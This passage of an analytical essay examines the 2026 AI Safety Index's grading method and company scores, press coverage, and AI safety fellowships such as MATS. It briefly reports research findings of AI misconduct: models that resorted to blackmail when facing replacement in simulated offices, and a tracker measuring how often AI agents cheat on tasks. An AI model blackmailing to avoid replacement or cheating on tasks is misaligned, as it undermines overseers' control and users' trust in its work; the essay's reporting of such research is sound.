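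- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators) covers how companies test their models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders can test them before release.
- **Current harms** (9) covers results on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks** (4) covers the documents in which companies set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous.
- **Existential safety** (4) covers plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities.
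- **Governance and accountability** (4) covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing** (10) covers what companies disclose, which voluntary codes they sign and how they lobby on safety laws.

Most of the evidence is public, including the companies' own technical reports and policies, news stories, and results on other organizations' benchmarks. In April 2026 the institute also emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

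In June, staff gave all this to the reviewers, most of whom are academics working on AI safety or governance. Each reviewer graded only the domains that suited their expertise, giving each company one letter grade per domain. They graded companies against a written absolute scale rather than against each other. But the institute fixed no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could treat a company's whistleblowing record as decisive while another barely considered it. The institute then averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domains to get an overall score.

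This freedom over weights visibly affected at least one indicator, military use of AI, which was new in this edition. Six of the nine companies were pursuing defence work, and the other three faced American allegations of military ties, which Z.ai and Alibaba deny. Yet according to the institute, the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic.

### The Summer 2026 scores

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
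| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
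| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute uses the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a D+ 1.3 and an F 0. Judging by the published scores, it rounds down, so a company needs the full 2.70 for a B-, and Anthropic fell 0.04 short. Rounding to the nearest letter would have given Anthropic a B- and xAI a D- instead of an F, from the same reviewer scores. The report's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but its tables give a C, which looks right because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is below the 2.30 needed for a C+.

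Some of the ranks depend on very small differences in score. Z.ai finished ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. If all seven reviewers graded risk assessment, and one of them had given Alibaba a D- there instead of an F, its score in the domain would have risen by 0.7/7 = 0.1 and its overall score by 0.1/6 ≈ 0.017, enough to put it ahead of Z.ai. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI is much more solid, since it is more than one step of the scale (a C to a C+, say) averaged over all six domains. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much the reviewers disagreed or put a margin of error on any score.

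### A D+ inside a C+

Existential safety was the one domain in which every company did badly. It is also the domain closest to the fear that led most people in this dispute to care about AI companies. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which scored above the rest only because they had published more relevant research and done more to support outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate."

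Anthropic's D+ in existential safety has little effect on its overall grade. Its six domain grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. (The published score of 2.66 is slightly higher because the letters round down.) Without existential safety, the average is 2.80, a B-. The D+ therefore lowers Anthropic's overall grade by about a quarter of a point, from a B- to a C+.

If existential safety counted for half of the total, Anthropic would get

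½ × 1.3 + ½ × 2.80 = 2.05,

which is a C.

This is only approximate, because the institute publishes neither the reviewers' individual scores nor the exact averages for each domain. But the overall scores make it possible to put limits on the error. Let *S* be a company's published overall score and *e* its exact score for existential safety. The other five domains must then average (6*S* − *e*)/5, and the reweighted score is

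½*e* + ½(6*S* − *e*)/5 = 0.6*S* + 0.4*e*.

If the institute does round down, a D+ can mean any score from 1.3 up to 1.7. Anthropic's reweighted score would then lie between 2.12 and 2.28, a C at either end. OpenAI would get between 1.89 and 2.05, and Google DeepMind between 1.61 and 1.73. All three scores fall by between a quarter and a little over half a point, and the order stays the same.

Weighting every domain equally is no more neutral than any other weighting, because it treats a company's plan for keeping control of a superhuman system as exactly as important as its information sharing. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager might reasonably ignore existential safety and look at current harms. The institute publishes every domain grade, so readers can apply their own weights, but people mostly repeat the overall grade.

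### Credit for disclosure and for agreement

Companies control most of what the reviewers see. The institute acknowledges in its section on limitations that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, can't verify companies' claims, and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It could not assess how much the companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. It also thinks that its focus on documents may lead it to undervalue safety culture, that benchmarks and recorded incidents probably understate real harm, and that the reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements.

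The index will therefore underrate a careful company that says little and overrate a careless one that documents itself well. In the earlier model, good documentation raises *b*, the share of careless companies that pass. The auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose could catch some of this because they would see inside the companies, which the index's reviewers mostly can't do.

The reviewers thought that reassuring statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match what the companies did, and the institute concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice." This conclusion is fair, but it is inconsistent with the index's use of several indicators that record stated commitments. One is whether a company signed the pledges made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which included publishing a safety framework. Z.ai and Mistral both signed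 but have not published one. Reviewers seem to have given companies in this position a little credit for signing, though one reviewer dismissed such pledges as generic.

Another indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The five companies that answered rank above the four that did not. This could be because companies with good practices have more reason to describe them, and because the answers gave reviewers evidence they would not otherwise have had. But the direct credit for answering could matter too. If a reviewer weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, each would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, and the difference between an A and an F on the survey indicator would be worth 4.0/60 ≈ 0.07. That is more than the gap between Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba, which didn't, and enough to lift xAI from an F to a D-. Nobody outside the panel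 knows what weights the reviewers used, so these figures are only illustrative.

The institute also scores companies on whether they endorsed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Among the companies' leaders, only Z.ai's chief executive had signed. A handful of current staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed as individuals. This indicator measures whether a company agrees with a policy, not whether it runs its tests properly. The reviewers don't appear to have given it much weight, since Z.ai got a D for information sharing, the same grade as Alibaba and xAI, which had no signatories.

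Chinese companies are hard to compare with American ones because they make fewer voluntary commitments and face more binding rules. The institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law to help, but says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect their regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership." That distinction matters if the grade is meant to measure a company's character, but a legal duty may predict a company's behavior better than a promise does. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development at dangerous thresholds, which they could do because the pledges were voluntary.

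Mistral, which came last, complained that the method penalizes companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The company told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The complaint is reasonable for some indicators, such as the one on preventing customers from training a model's safeguards away. But open weights don't explain Mistral's F for governance, because a company that releases them can still publish a whistleblowing policy, or the safety framework Mistral promised in Seoul.

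### Rank and grade

A grade compares a company with a standard, while a rank compares it with the other companies in the table. One of the nine companies would come first even if all were reckless, and one would come last even if all were careful. The fact that some company came first therefore gives a legislator no reason to change their view of how careful the industry is.

Ranks are still useful to people who have to choose from the available options, such as a customer comparing chatbots or an engineer with offers from two companies. They mostly want to know which option is better. Ranks become misleading when someone uses them to decide whether any of the options is good enough.

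A company's rank can also change when the company itself hasn't. Meta rose from sixth to fourth between the last two editions, and its grade improved from a D to a D+. But xAI fell from fourth to seventh, which would have moved Meta up one place even if Meta had changed nothing.

Grades depend on how strict the panel is. Axios noted that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and being worried about AI doesn't disqualify someone from judging AI safety. A more lenient panel might have given Anthropic a B, but it would probably have ranked the companies in much the same order, since strict reviewers tend to mark everyone down. So a reader who thinks the panel is alarmist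 has a reason to disregard Anthropic's C+ but still accept its first place, which is the interpretation most favorable to Anthropic.

One of the reviewers accused the companies themselves of "safety-washing" by promoting their products as safer than the alternatives when, for the largest risks, the differences are marginal. If the reviewer is right, a ranking has the side effect of drawing attention to those marginal differences.

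### What the headlines reported

The first of the institute's key findings is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "stay on top," which an editor could easily have turned into a flattering headline. The companies' retreat from their pledges is sixth on the list, and their poor results on existential safety are seventh.

Most of the coverage instead emphasised the industry's shortcomings. Axios and the public-radio programme Here & Now, in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), both put the retreat in their headlines. The news agency AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) led with the industry's failure and mentioned Anthropic's first place in the summary underneath. The technology site eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) focused on how low the highest grade was and suggested that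 this raised new questions about AI vendors' governance, which is a useful framing for readers who buy software.

Some headlines were friendlier to Anthropic. *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, opened by reporting that Anthropic had "eclipsed its competitors," though its full headline added that no firm had earned more than a C+. A year earlier, Voronoi's chart *Anthropic Scores Best in AI Safety Report* mentioned the C+ only in the text below its title. Asianet Newsable's financial-news story on the same edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), named the leaders together with their weak grades. Anthropic led that edition with 2.64, almost exactly its 2026 score.

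Krishan (2026), *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, is critical of Anthropic but makes the boldest claim for its safety. The article begins by calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world" and attributes this verdict to independent experts. It then discusses a reported link between Anthropic's technology and an American missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that such a use would not break the company's rules because a human made the final decision.

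The reviewers had ranked Anthropic first among nine companies that the institute had mostly chosen for capability. They had given it a C+ and criticized its "questionable military engagements," and had never called it the safest AI company in the world. Krishan uses "safest" ironically in the headline, in quotation marks, so few readers will be reassured. But the headline shows how easily a ranking can become a superlative, because Krishan had clearly read the criticism and agreed with it, and still turned "first of nine" into "safest in the world."

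These eight stories are a small sample, and they reflect what editors considered news, not what readers later remember. Still, they suggest that the simplest form of the complaint, that the press turns the index into an advertisement for the winner, is mostly wrong about the 2026 edition. The index also gets far more attention than any vacancy on a job board. The Future of Life Institute lists coverage of earlier editions in publications including *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, *The Economist* and *Nature*. Their readers are much more likely than 80,000 Hours job board readers to be legislators or investors, so the difference between a rank and a grade matters more.

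### Whether companies advertise their rank

There is little public evidence that companies cite their place in the index when they sell, recruit or lobby. Anthropic has the strongest results to cite, but no page where it does so is easy to find. An Anthropic safety and security information sheet for business customers promises "Industry-Leading Safety," fewer PR crises and a lower chance of fines. Its supporting example is praise from a product manager at GitLab, a software company that tested Anthropic's model.

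The published letter grade may discourage companies from exploiting their rank. A company that wrote "ranked first for safety" would invite customers to look up the index, where they would find the C+, the D+ and the advice to restore its broken pledge. A testimonial has no such drawback. This is a guess, though, and the lack of a web page promoting the rank is weak evidence that companies don't use it. Sales presentations, conversations with recruits and briefings for legislators are mostly private, and a lobbyist can mention a first place without handing over the report card. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could also promote their places near the top, but whether they do is an open question.

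### Other rankings give other orders

Even within the index, the order of the companies depends on what is measured. On safety frameworks, Meta gets a C-, xAI a D and Alibaba a D-. On current harms, Alibaba gets a C-, Meta a D- and xAI an F. Alibaba has published no safety framework, but its benchmark results were better than reviewers had expected. xAI has published one, but reviewers failed it on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of children.

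Anthropic leads five of the six domains, but OpenAI leads on risk assessment, where reviewers credited it with testing for the widest range of dangers. All three leading companies have a C+ in that domain, so readers can't see OpenAI's lead from the letter grades alone.

Tests of model behavior rank the companies in yet another order. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI came first, with GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic second, with Claude Fable 5.2 cheating in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, but another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did even worse than Grok, at 62.8%.

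| Company | Place among these four in the AI Safety Index | Model that Gray Swan tested | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Google | 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | 3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | 4 | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Google's two results are a problem for any ranking of companies, because one company can release a model that cheats in one run out of twelve and another that cheats in most runs. A customer can't tell from a single grade for "Google DeepMind" which of the two is in the product they are buying. The tracker can show that a model behaves well in 25 scenarios, but not whether its maker protects whistleblowers or would delay a dangerous release. The ranking and the tracker also aren't fully comparable, because the institute stopped collecting evidence in June and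 Gray Swan tested newer models.

The tracker also provides some evidence on Mistral's complaint. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst overall. Open-weight companies therefore do badly even when graders assess behaviour, where a lack of published policies can't count against them. Mistral could answer that a fair test would include the controls its customers add.

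Other assessments are narrower than the index. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, rates only the companies' published safety frameworks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University, measures how much developers disclose, so a developer could do well on it by candidly describing bad practices. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, which he last updated in September 2025, tracked what the companies were doing to prevent catastrophe.

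These assessments are not fully independent of one another. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and the evidence for them, from SaferAI, although its own reviewers did the grading. It also used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research and benchmark results from Stanford and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Sharing sources is sensible because it avoids collecting the same documents twice. But if SaferAI has overlooked a flaw in a company's framework, the institute's reviewers may overlook it too. As with the endorsers who copied one another in the earlier example, good results from both are weaker evidence than two independent endorsements. The disagreement between the index and Gray Swan's tracker is more informative because they rely on different evidence. Researchers who study ESG ratings have examined this kind of disagreement in much more detail.

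### The case for grading companies

The index does better than a job board on the point that troubled Habryka most, because it can give bad marks, and 26 of the 54 domain grades are a D- or worse. The institute also publishes the grading sheets it gave the reviewers, so a reader who thinks a company deserved a better grade can look up the evidence.

Comparing companies makes omissions easier to see. A company's failure to publish its whistleblowing policy is more conspicuous when two competitors have published theirs. Anthropic publishes both the standing instructions it gives its models and a long description of how it wants them to behave, which makes it hard for Google DeepMind, which publishes neither, to argue that no company could. Reviewers can also mark down companies whose conduct is worse than their policies. They gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks for quality but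 lowered its grade because the company had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticizing it and had suppressed dissent in other ways.

Defenders of the index also say it influences the companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting internal discussions, and that the number of companies taking part "shows that they care." Participation is weaker evidence of that than it seems, because the institute gives companies credit for taking part. Evidence from other industries bears on the separate question of whether being graded changes how companies behave.

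A more certain benefit of the survey is that it gets companies to put information about their practices on the record. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing for the risks of using its models internally "was only completed after some period of broad internal use." No other company disclosed anything about how its outside testing related to internal use. OpenAI also said it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident, although California law already requires it to report the worst ones within 15 days. Someone reading the company's published safety documents might have assumed otherwise on both points, and legislators can use either answer regardless of how the companies rank.

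## Fellowships and training programs that supply AI companies with staff

Safety fellowships pay people to spend a few months on AI safety research under an experienced mentor. Many mentors work at frontier AI companies, so the same person can choose an applicant, supervise the project, write the reference and help to hire the fellow afterwards. Company staff play a much bigger part in these fellowships than in 80,000 Hours' job listings or the grades given by the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, which the companies don't decide.

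The largest of these programs is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a nonprofit that started in late 2021. By mid-2026, it had trained more than 500 researchers.

### How a fellow gets from application to job

MATS now runs three fellowships a year. The latest lasted ten weeks and ended on 4 December 2026. Fellows received $5,000 a month and another $8,000 a month for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. Philanthropists pay for this, and the mentors volunteer.

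Mentors also have to apply to MATS. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers offered to mentor and asked for 223 fellows, nearly three times the 80 that MATS expected to accept. MATS chose among the mentors using experts' opinions of the various research directions. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, regards mentors as its main clients and says that they, rather than MATS staff, decide which fellows get in.

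About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. MATS used a language model to screen out those who clearly fell below a minimum bar, and then to grade the rest. For its empirical research track it combined the grades into a score,

0.50*R* + 0.35*T* + 0.15*S*,

where *R* is research skill, *T* technical execution and *S* soft skills. MATS first multiplied *R* by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the research they wanted to do. If each grade runs from 0 to 1, an applicant with perfect research skill in a distant field loses 0.20, which is more than the entire weight of soft skills.

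About 600 people reached the last stage, in which they applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS made offers to about 120 people, roughly one in 18 of the original applicants.

Most fellows then work on their own research project, which they plan with their mentor in the first weeks. Those who do well can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. In recent cohorts, about 80% of applicants received one.

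In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to find out how safety organizations choose staff. Most of the organizations had too few senior people to supervise beginners, so they couldn't risk a bad hire. They most valued having worked with the candidate or a strong reference from a colleague they trusted, and a fellowship provides both. Academic references counted for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant."

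Fellows who join frontier AI companies mostly go into research. Interviewees distinguished safety researchers, who test new ideas, from the engineers who build those ideas into products. The companies mostly fill the engineering jobs from their existing staff.

Nina Panickssery joined MATS in summer 2023 under Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, and published a prize-winning paper on steering language models. Panickssery then became a research scientist at Anthropic and later mentored MATS fellows.

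### Programs that the companies run

Anthropic's fellowship works much like MATS, except that Anthropic sets the research priorities. Fellows spend four months on projects that mentors pitch to them. According to Anthropic, over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. A January 2026 advertisement for security fellows put the share who had received a full-time offer at over 40%. The difference between the figures doesn't show a decline, because some people turn offers down. Anthropic also lists interest in a full-time job there among the signs of a suitable applicant, so the fellowship fairly openly serves as a long work trial too.

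The fellows do real research, and some of it is useful to Anthropic. One fellow developed a method that needs only a few examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and the company now uses it. Other results were less flattering to the industry. Fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated offices and found that models from several companies resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement.

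OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship in April, running from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows receive a stipend, computing resources and OpenAI mentors, but no access to the company's internal systems. They can work at Constellation, a Berkeley center that houses several safety organizations and runs its own fellowship, and applicants send questions to a Constellation email address. Independent and company-run programs are therefore hard to separate, since an independent safety organization is helping OpenAI with its fellowship, just as company employees help MATS with theirs.

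The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) pointed out that the announcement came hours after an investigation in *The New Yorker*, which reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and dropped safety from the most significant activities listed in its tax filings. OpenAI can't have organized a fellowship in a few hours, but it could have timed the announcement. The more substantial criticism is that outsiders without internal access can't replace the teams that OpenAI closed.

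### What each side gains

This arrangement can improve the reputations of the program, the company and the fellow, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these gains than for others.

| Who gains | What they gain | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program | Placements to cite as proof of success | Documented in MATS's own publicity |
| Program | Prestige from well-known mentors | MATS advertises their employers; the effect on applicants is inferred |
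| Company | Recruits whom its staff have already seen at work | Documented |
| Company | A better reputation for safety | Inferred |
| Fellow | A credential and a trusted reference | Documented by fellows' own accounts |

MATS says on its *Summer 2025* page that alumni have joined "alignment organizations, including Anthropic and MIRI." Grouping the two is generous to Anthropic, which makes its money by building and selling frontier models, while MIRI is a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. MATS has also used company jobs as a measure of quality. In winter 2023–24, mentors judged that 41% of the 56 fellows they assessed could get an offer from an AI company's safety team.

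Fellows confirm that the credential matters. MATS asked alumni in a 2025 survey how the program had helped them, and 123 responded. Better skills had the most mentions, at 32, but a stronger résumé had 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21.

The evidence is weakest on whether these programs improve a company's reputation. Visitors to the MATS website see Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI named beside independent research groups and may well think better of the three companies as a result, but there seems to be no survey of what visitors conclude. The listing gives them little reason to think better of the companies, because MATS picks mentors for their research, and a careless company can employ an excellent researcher. In the terms of the earlier model, *a* and *b* are probably close together, so most of any gain in reputation would be unearned legitimacy.

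### Where the alumni go

MATS says in its recruiting material that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. A mid-2026 mailing limits the claim to people who graduated before 2025, which leaves out the many who have finished since.

The most detailed public breakdown comes from a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four cohorts, which 72 people answered, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment, 29% did alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on capabilities. Two more alumni reported capabilities work too late to be counted, and MATS disclosed them in a correction. Including them would raise the share to 3 in 74, or 4%. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general ability, though one of them also worked on alignment. The third was at a start-up accelerator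 and described the work as boosting safety.

About 85 alumni didn't answer, and people who had left for capabilities roles may have been less willing to reply to a safety program. If 10% of the missing alumni had taken such roles, the true share would have been about 6%.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay avoided the problem of non-response by collecting 647 public profiles of alumni from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. He estimated that about 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. About 4.5%, or some 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. Clay warned that he had produced these figures quickly and without a formal definition of safety work. His data also leave out anyone who didn't mention a fellowship on LinkedIn.

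A commenter from MATS has since said that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. If 80% work in safety, this implies that about 10% work on capabilities, several times the share in the 2024 survey. The commenter didn't explain how MATS counted these jobs.

None of these sources gives the share of independent programs' alumni who join frontier AI companies in any role. Clay's 4.5% excludes safety teams, where most people would expect a safety fellow to go. The sources also don't track the same people from year to year, so they can't show how many take a safety job at a company and later move to other work there.

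### An audit of 17 programs

In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 talent programs, including MATS, Anthropic's fellowship and Constellation's. The specialist used AI to search for the programs' published claims about their results, then checked every figure against the live page. The specialist estimated that funders had put at least $70 million into such programs.

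None of the 17 programs had published a comparison group, such as rejected applicants, matched outsiders or people turned away at random. None had chosen its measures of success before a cohort started. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, two published caveats next to their headline figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. BlueDot Impact, which had raised $35 million, advertised that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term or say how many graduates it had counted.

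The auditor praised MATS as one of the most transparent programs but noted that about 30% of alumni in its 2024 survey would have taken part without a stipend. People that eager might well have entered safety research without MATS, in which case part of the program's apparent success comes from selecting them.

Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers faster, and doesn't claim that they would never have got there otherwise. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of such programs, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had never shared the results publicly. The audit's count of zero therefore covers only published comparisons. Private ones may exist, but applicants and smaller donors can't use them to check the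 program's impact.

AI Safety Camp, one of the poorer programs, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Kidd suggested that it did so because its fundraising had mostly failed, and that richer programs had no strong incentive to follow. This is probably true, and it supports the auditor's complaint, since funders have been willing to fund the largest programs without careful evidence.

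In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving reports results from a 2023 survey of people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to (Bergal, 2026). Of those surveyed, 60% named a program or organization that her team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. These programs and organizations therefore probably have some effect. But the survey reached only people who had entered the field or come close, and they can't know what they would have done without that support.

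### Comparing fellows with near-misses

The auditor proposed a fairly cheap way to find out. Programs score their applicants and turn most of them away, so those just above the cutoff should be much like those just below it. Any sizeable difference in their later careers is then probably due to the program. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. If *Y* is 1 for someone who works full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision and 0 for everyone else, the effect of the program at a cutoff score *k* is

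(average *Y* just above *k*) − (average *Y* just below *k*).

Programs already have the scores, and researchers could find most of the outcomes on LinkedIn. The researchers would need either applicants' consent or a documented legal basis for using the data. The design works only if the order of applicants near the cutoff is close to random, which seems likely. When a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior safety researchers, the changes from the first ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale.

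Small cohorts are the biggest obstacle to comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection. Suppose 80% of fellows and 60% of the near-misses end up in safety work. With 60 people in each group, the margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 16 points, so a study could barely detect it. With 12 in each group, the margin is 36 points, too large for the study to be useful. The auditor therefore recommended pooling several programs.

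MATS would also be difficult to study because dozens of mentors rank their own applicants, so there is no single cutoff. A study could compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first one they turned down. Some of those turned down would have joined another program, since 21.5% of the people in Clay's data had done more than one fellowship. If many did, the study would mostly compare MATS with other programs and underestimate how useful fellowships are.

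One program organizer objected, without data, that the best three fellows in a cohort of fifteen often achieve more than all the others combined, and that a study of people near the cutoff would miss them. The auditor, who also had no data, answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

Another commenter made a more demanding suggestion, that MATS should admit some good applicants by lottery. Kidd resisted this because he thought AI might match human abilities within a few years, and he didn't want to spend any of the mentors' time on weaker fellows. The auditor replied that this was an argument for the near-miss study, which uses past decisions and wouldn't make any cohort worse.

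### Whether placements make the companies more careful

Supporters of the programs point out that few people work on AI safety. One commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group (a deliberately pessimistic split), the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. This assumes that the ratio is what matters. The lower ratio would not much reassure someone who thinks the danger lies in how fast capabilities advance, because 500 more people would be working on them.

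Safety work is also hard to separate from capabilities work. Kidd said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that "all safety work is capabilities work." His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to guide its training. Researchers intended it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Kidd called the race between the companies very reckless, but he doubts anyone can stop it and wants more people working on safety at companies such as Anthropic.

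Habryka, who compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, is much more hostile to this route. He judges a program largely by whether it sends people to places where the incentives favor building more powerful AI. In his view, safety researchers at the companies have pressured many others into understating the risks, so each placement can do harm even if the new employee never works on capabilities. He offered no measurements of this pressure. People plausibly speak less freely about their employer, but company fellows published the blackmail results.

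The argument that programs put careful people inside the companies also depends on the fellows being careful. None of the three components of the MATS score is named for concern about AI risk, although applicants describe their motivation at the first stage. Habryka claimed that half of the people finishing MATS couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd said this was incorrect, but agreed that mentors increasingly select for skill in running experiments. A fellow who had attended two cohorts, two years apart, thought most participants were very concerned about AI risk, but had met some in the later cohort who seemed never to have thought about it.

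Both sides of this dispute expect placement rates to be high, so a placement rate can't settle it. Anthropic reports that over 35% of its fellows stayed to work on safety. Supporters see this as careful people gaining influence, while critics think the fellows give a company in the AI race both talent and credibility.

It is possible to write down what would settle it. Let *s*₁ be the share of fellows who go into safety work and *s*₀ the share who would have done so without the program, and let *k*₁ and *k*₀ be the same shares for capabilities work. Let *v* be the good that an extra safety worker does and *h* the harm that an extra capabilities worker does, both after allowing for whoever would otherwise have filled the job. If *c* is the harm per fellow from any unearned legitimacy that the company gains, the program does good on balance when

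(*s*₁ − *s*₀)*v* − (*k*₁ − *k*₀)*h* > *c*.

Published placement rates estimate only the share of fellows who work in safety after a program. If that share is 80%, the program may have added 60 safety workers per hundred fellows or only five, depending on whether 20% or 75% would have worked in safety anyway. A program could also help by drawing people away from capabilities work, because some fellows are programmers who might otherwise have taken capabilities jobs.

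The MATS commenter who gave the eight-to-one ratio guessed that one new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, or perhaps only ten. By either guess, eight safety workers easily outweigh one capabilities worker. But if safety work inside the companies mostly helps them sell products, *v* is near zero or negative, and the same ratio counts against MATS.

The near-miss study would leave *v*, *h* and *c* unknown. Unless the researchers recorded each person's employer and role separately, it would also count a safety job at Anthropic as a success, which is what the critics dispute. A reader asked Clay for such a breakdown, by company and type of job, and Clay offered to go back to the data.

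## What companies gain from ratings, index membership and labels

An endorsement benefits a company only if it changes what people do, for example by leading them to apply for a job, buy a product or settle a lawsuit for less. Hardly anyone has looked for such changes at frontier AI companies, but economists and management scholars have spent decades measuring what companies in other industries gain from sustainability indices, coffee labels, college rankings and motor races.

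Much of this research runs into the same difficulty. Companies that win endorsements may behave better than their rivals, or have better managers, and might have done well anyway. Let *Y*(*c*, *e*) be an outcome, such as the number of job applications, for a company with conduct *c*, where *e* is 1 if the company has the endorsement and 0 if it doesn't. The endorsement itself is worth

*Y*(*c*, 1) − *Y*(*c*, 0),

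with the same conduct in both terms. Comparing an endorsed company with an ordinary rival instead gives *Y*(*c*₁, 1) − *Y*(*c*₀, 0), which includes anything the company gains from its better conduct. A study can therefore show that a good reputation pays without showing that any particular list, grade or label does.

### Shareholders and fund investors

The Dow Jones Sustainability World Index was the first global stock index of companies chosen for their sustainability. Each year the 2,500 largest firms can apply by filling in a questionnaire, and the index's operator then announces which firms have joined, stayed or left. Researchers use these announcements for event studies, which measure a share's abnormal return, the difference between its actual return and the return expected from the market's movement. If a share normally moves in step with the market and rises 1.4% on a day when the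 market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 0.4%.

The earlier event studies had inconsistent results. Cheung's *Do stock investors value corporate sustainability?* looked at American shares from 2002 to 2008 and found no strong reaction to the announcements. Shares rose on the day they entered the index and fell on the day they left it, but both effects were temporary. The changes had already been announced, so the most likely explanation is that funds tracking the index had to trade that day. *Asymmetry in Stock Market Reactions to Changes in Membership* (2017) reported that the market reacted negatively, on average, when a firm joined.

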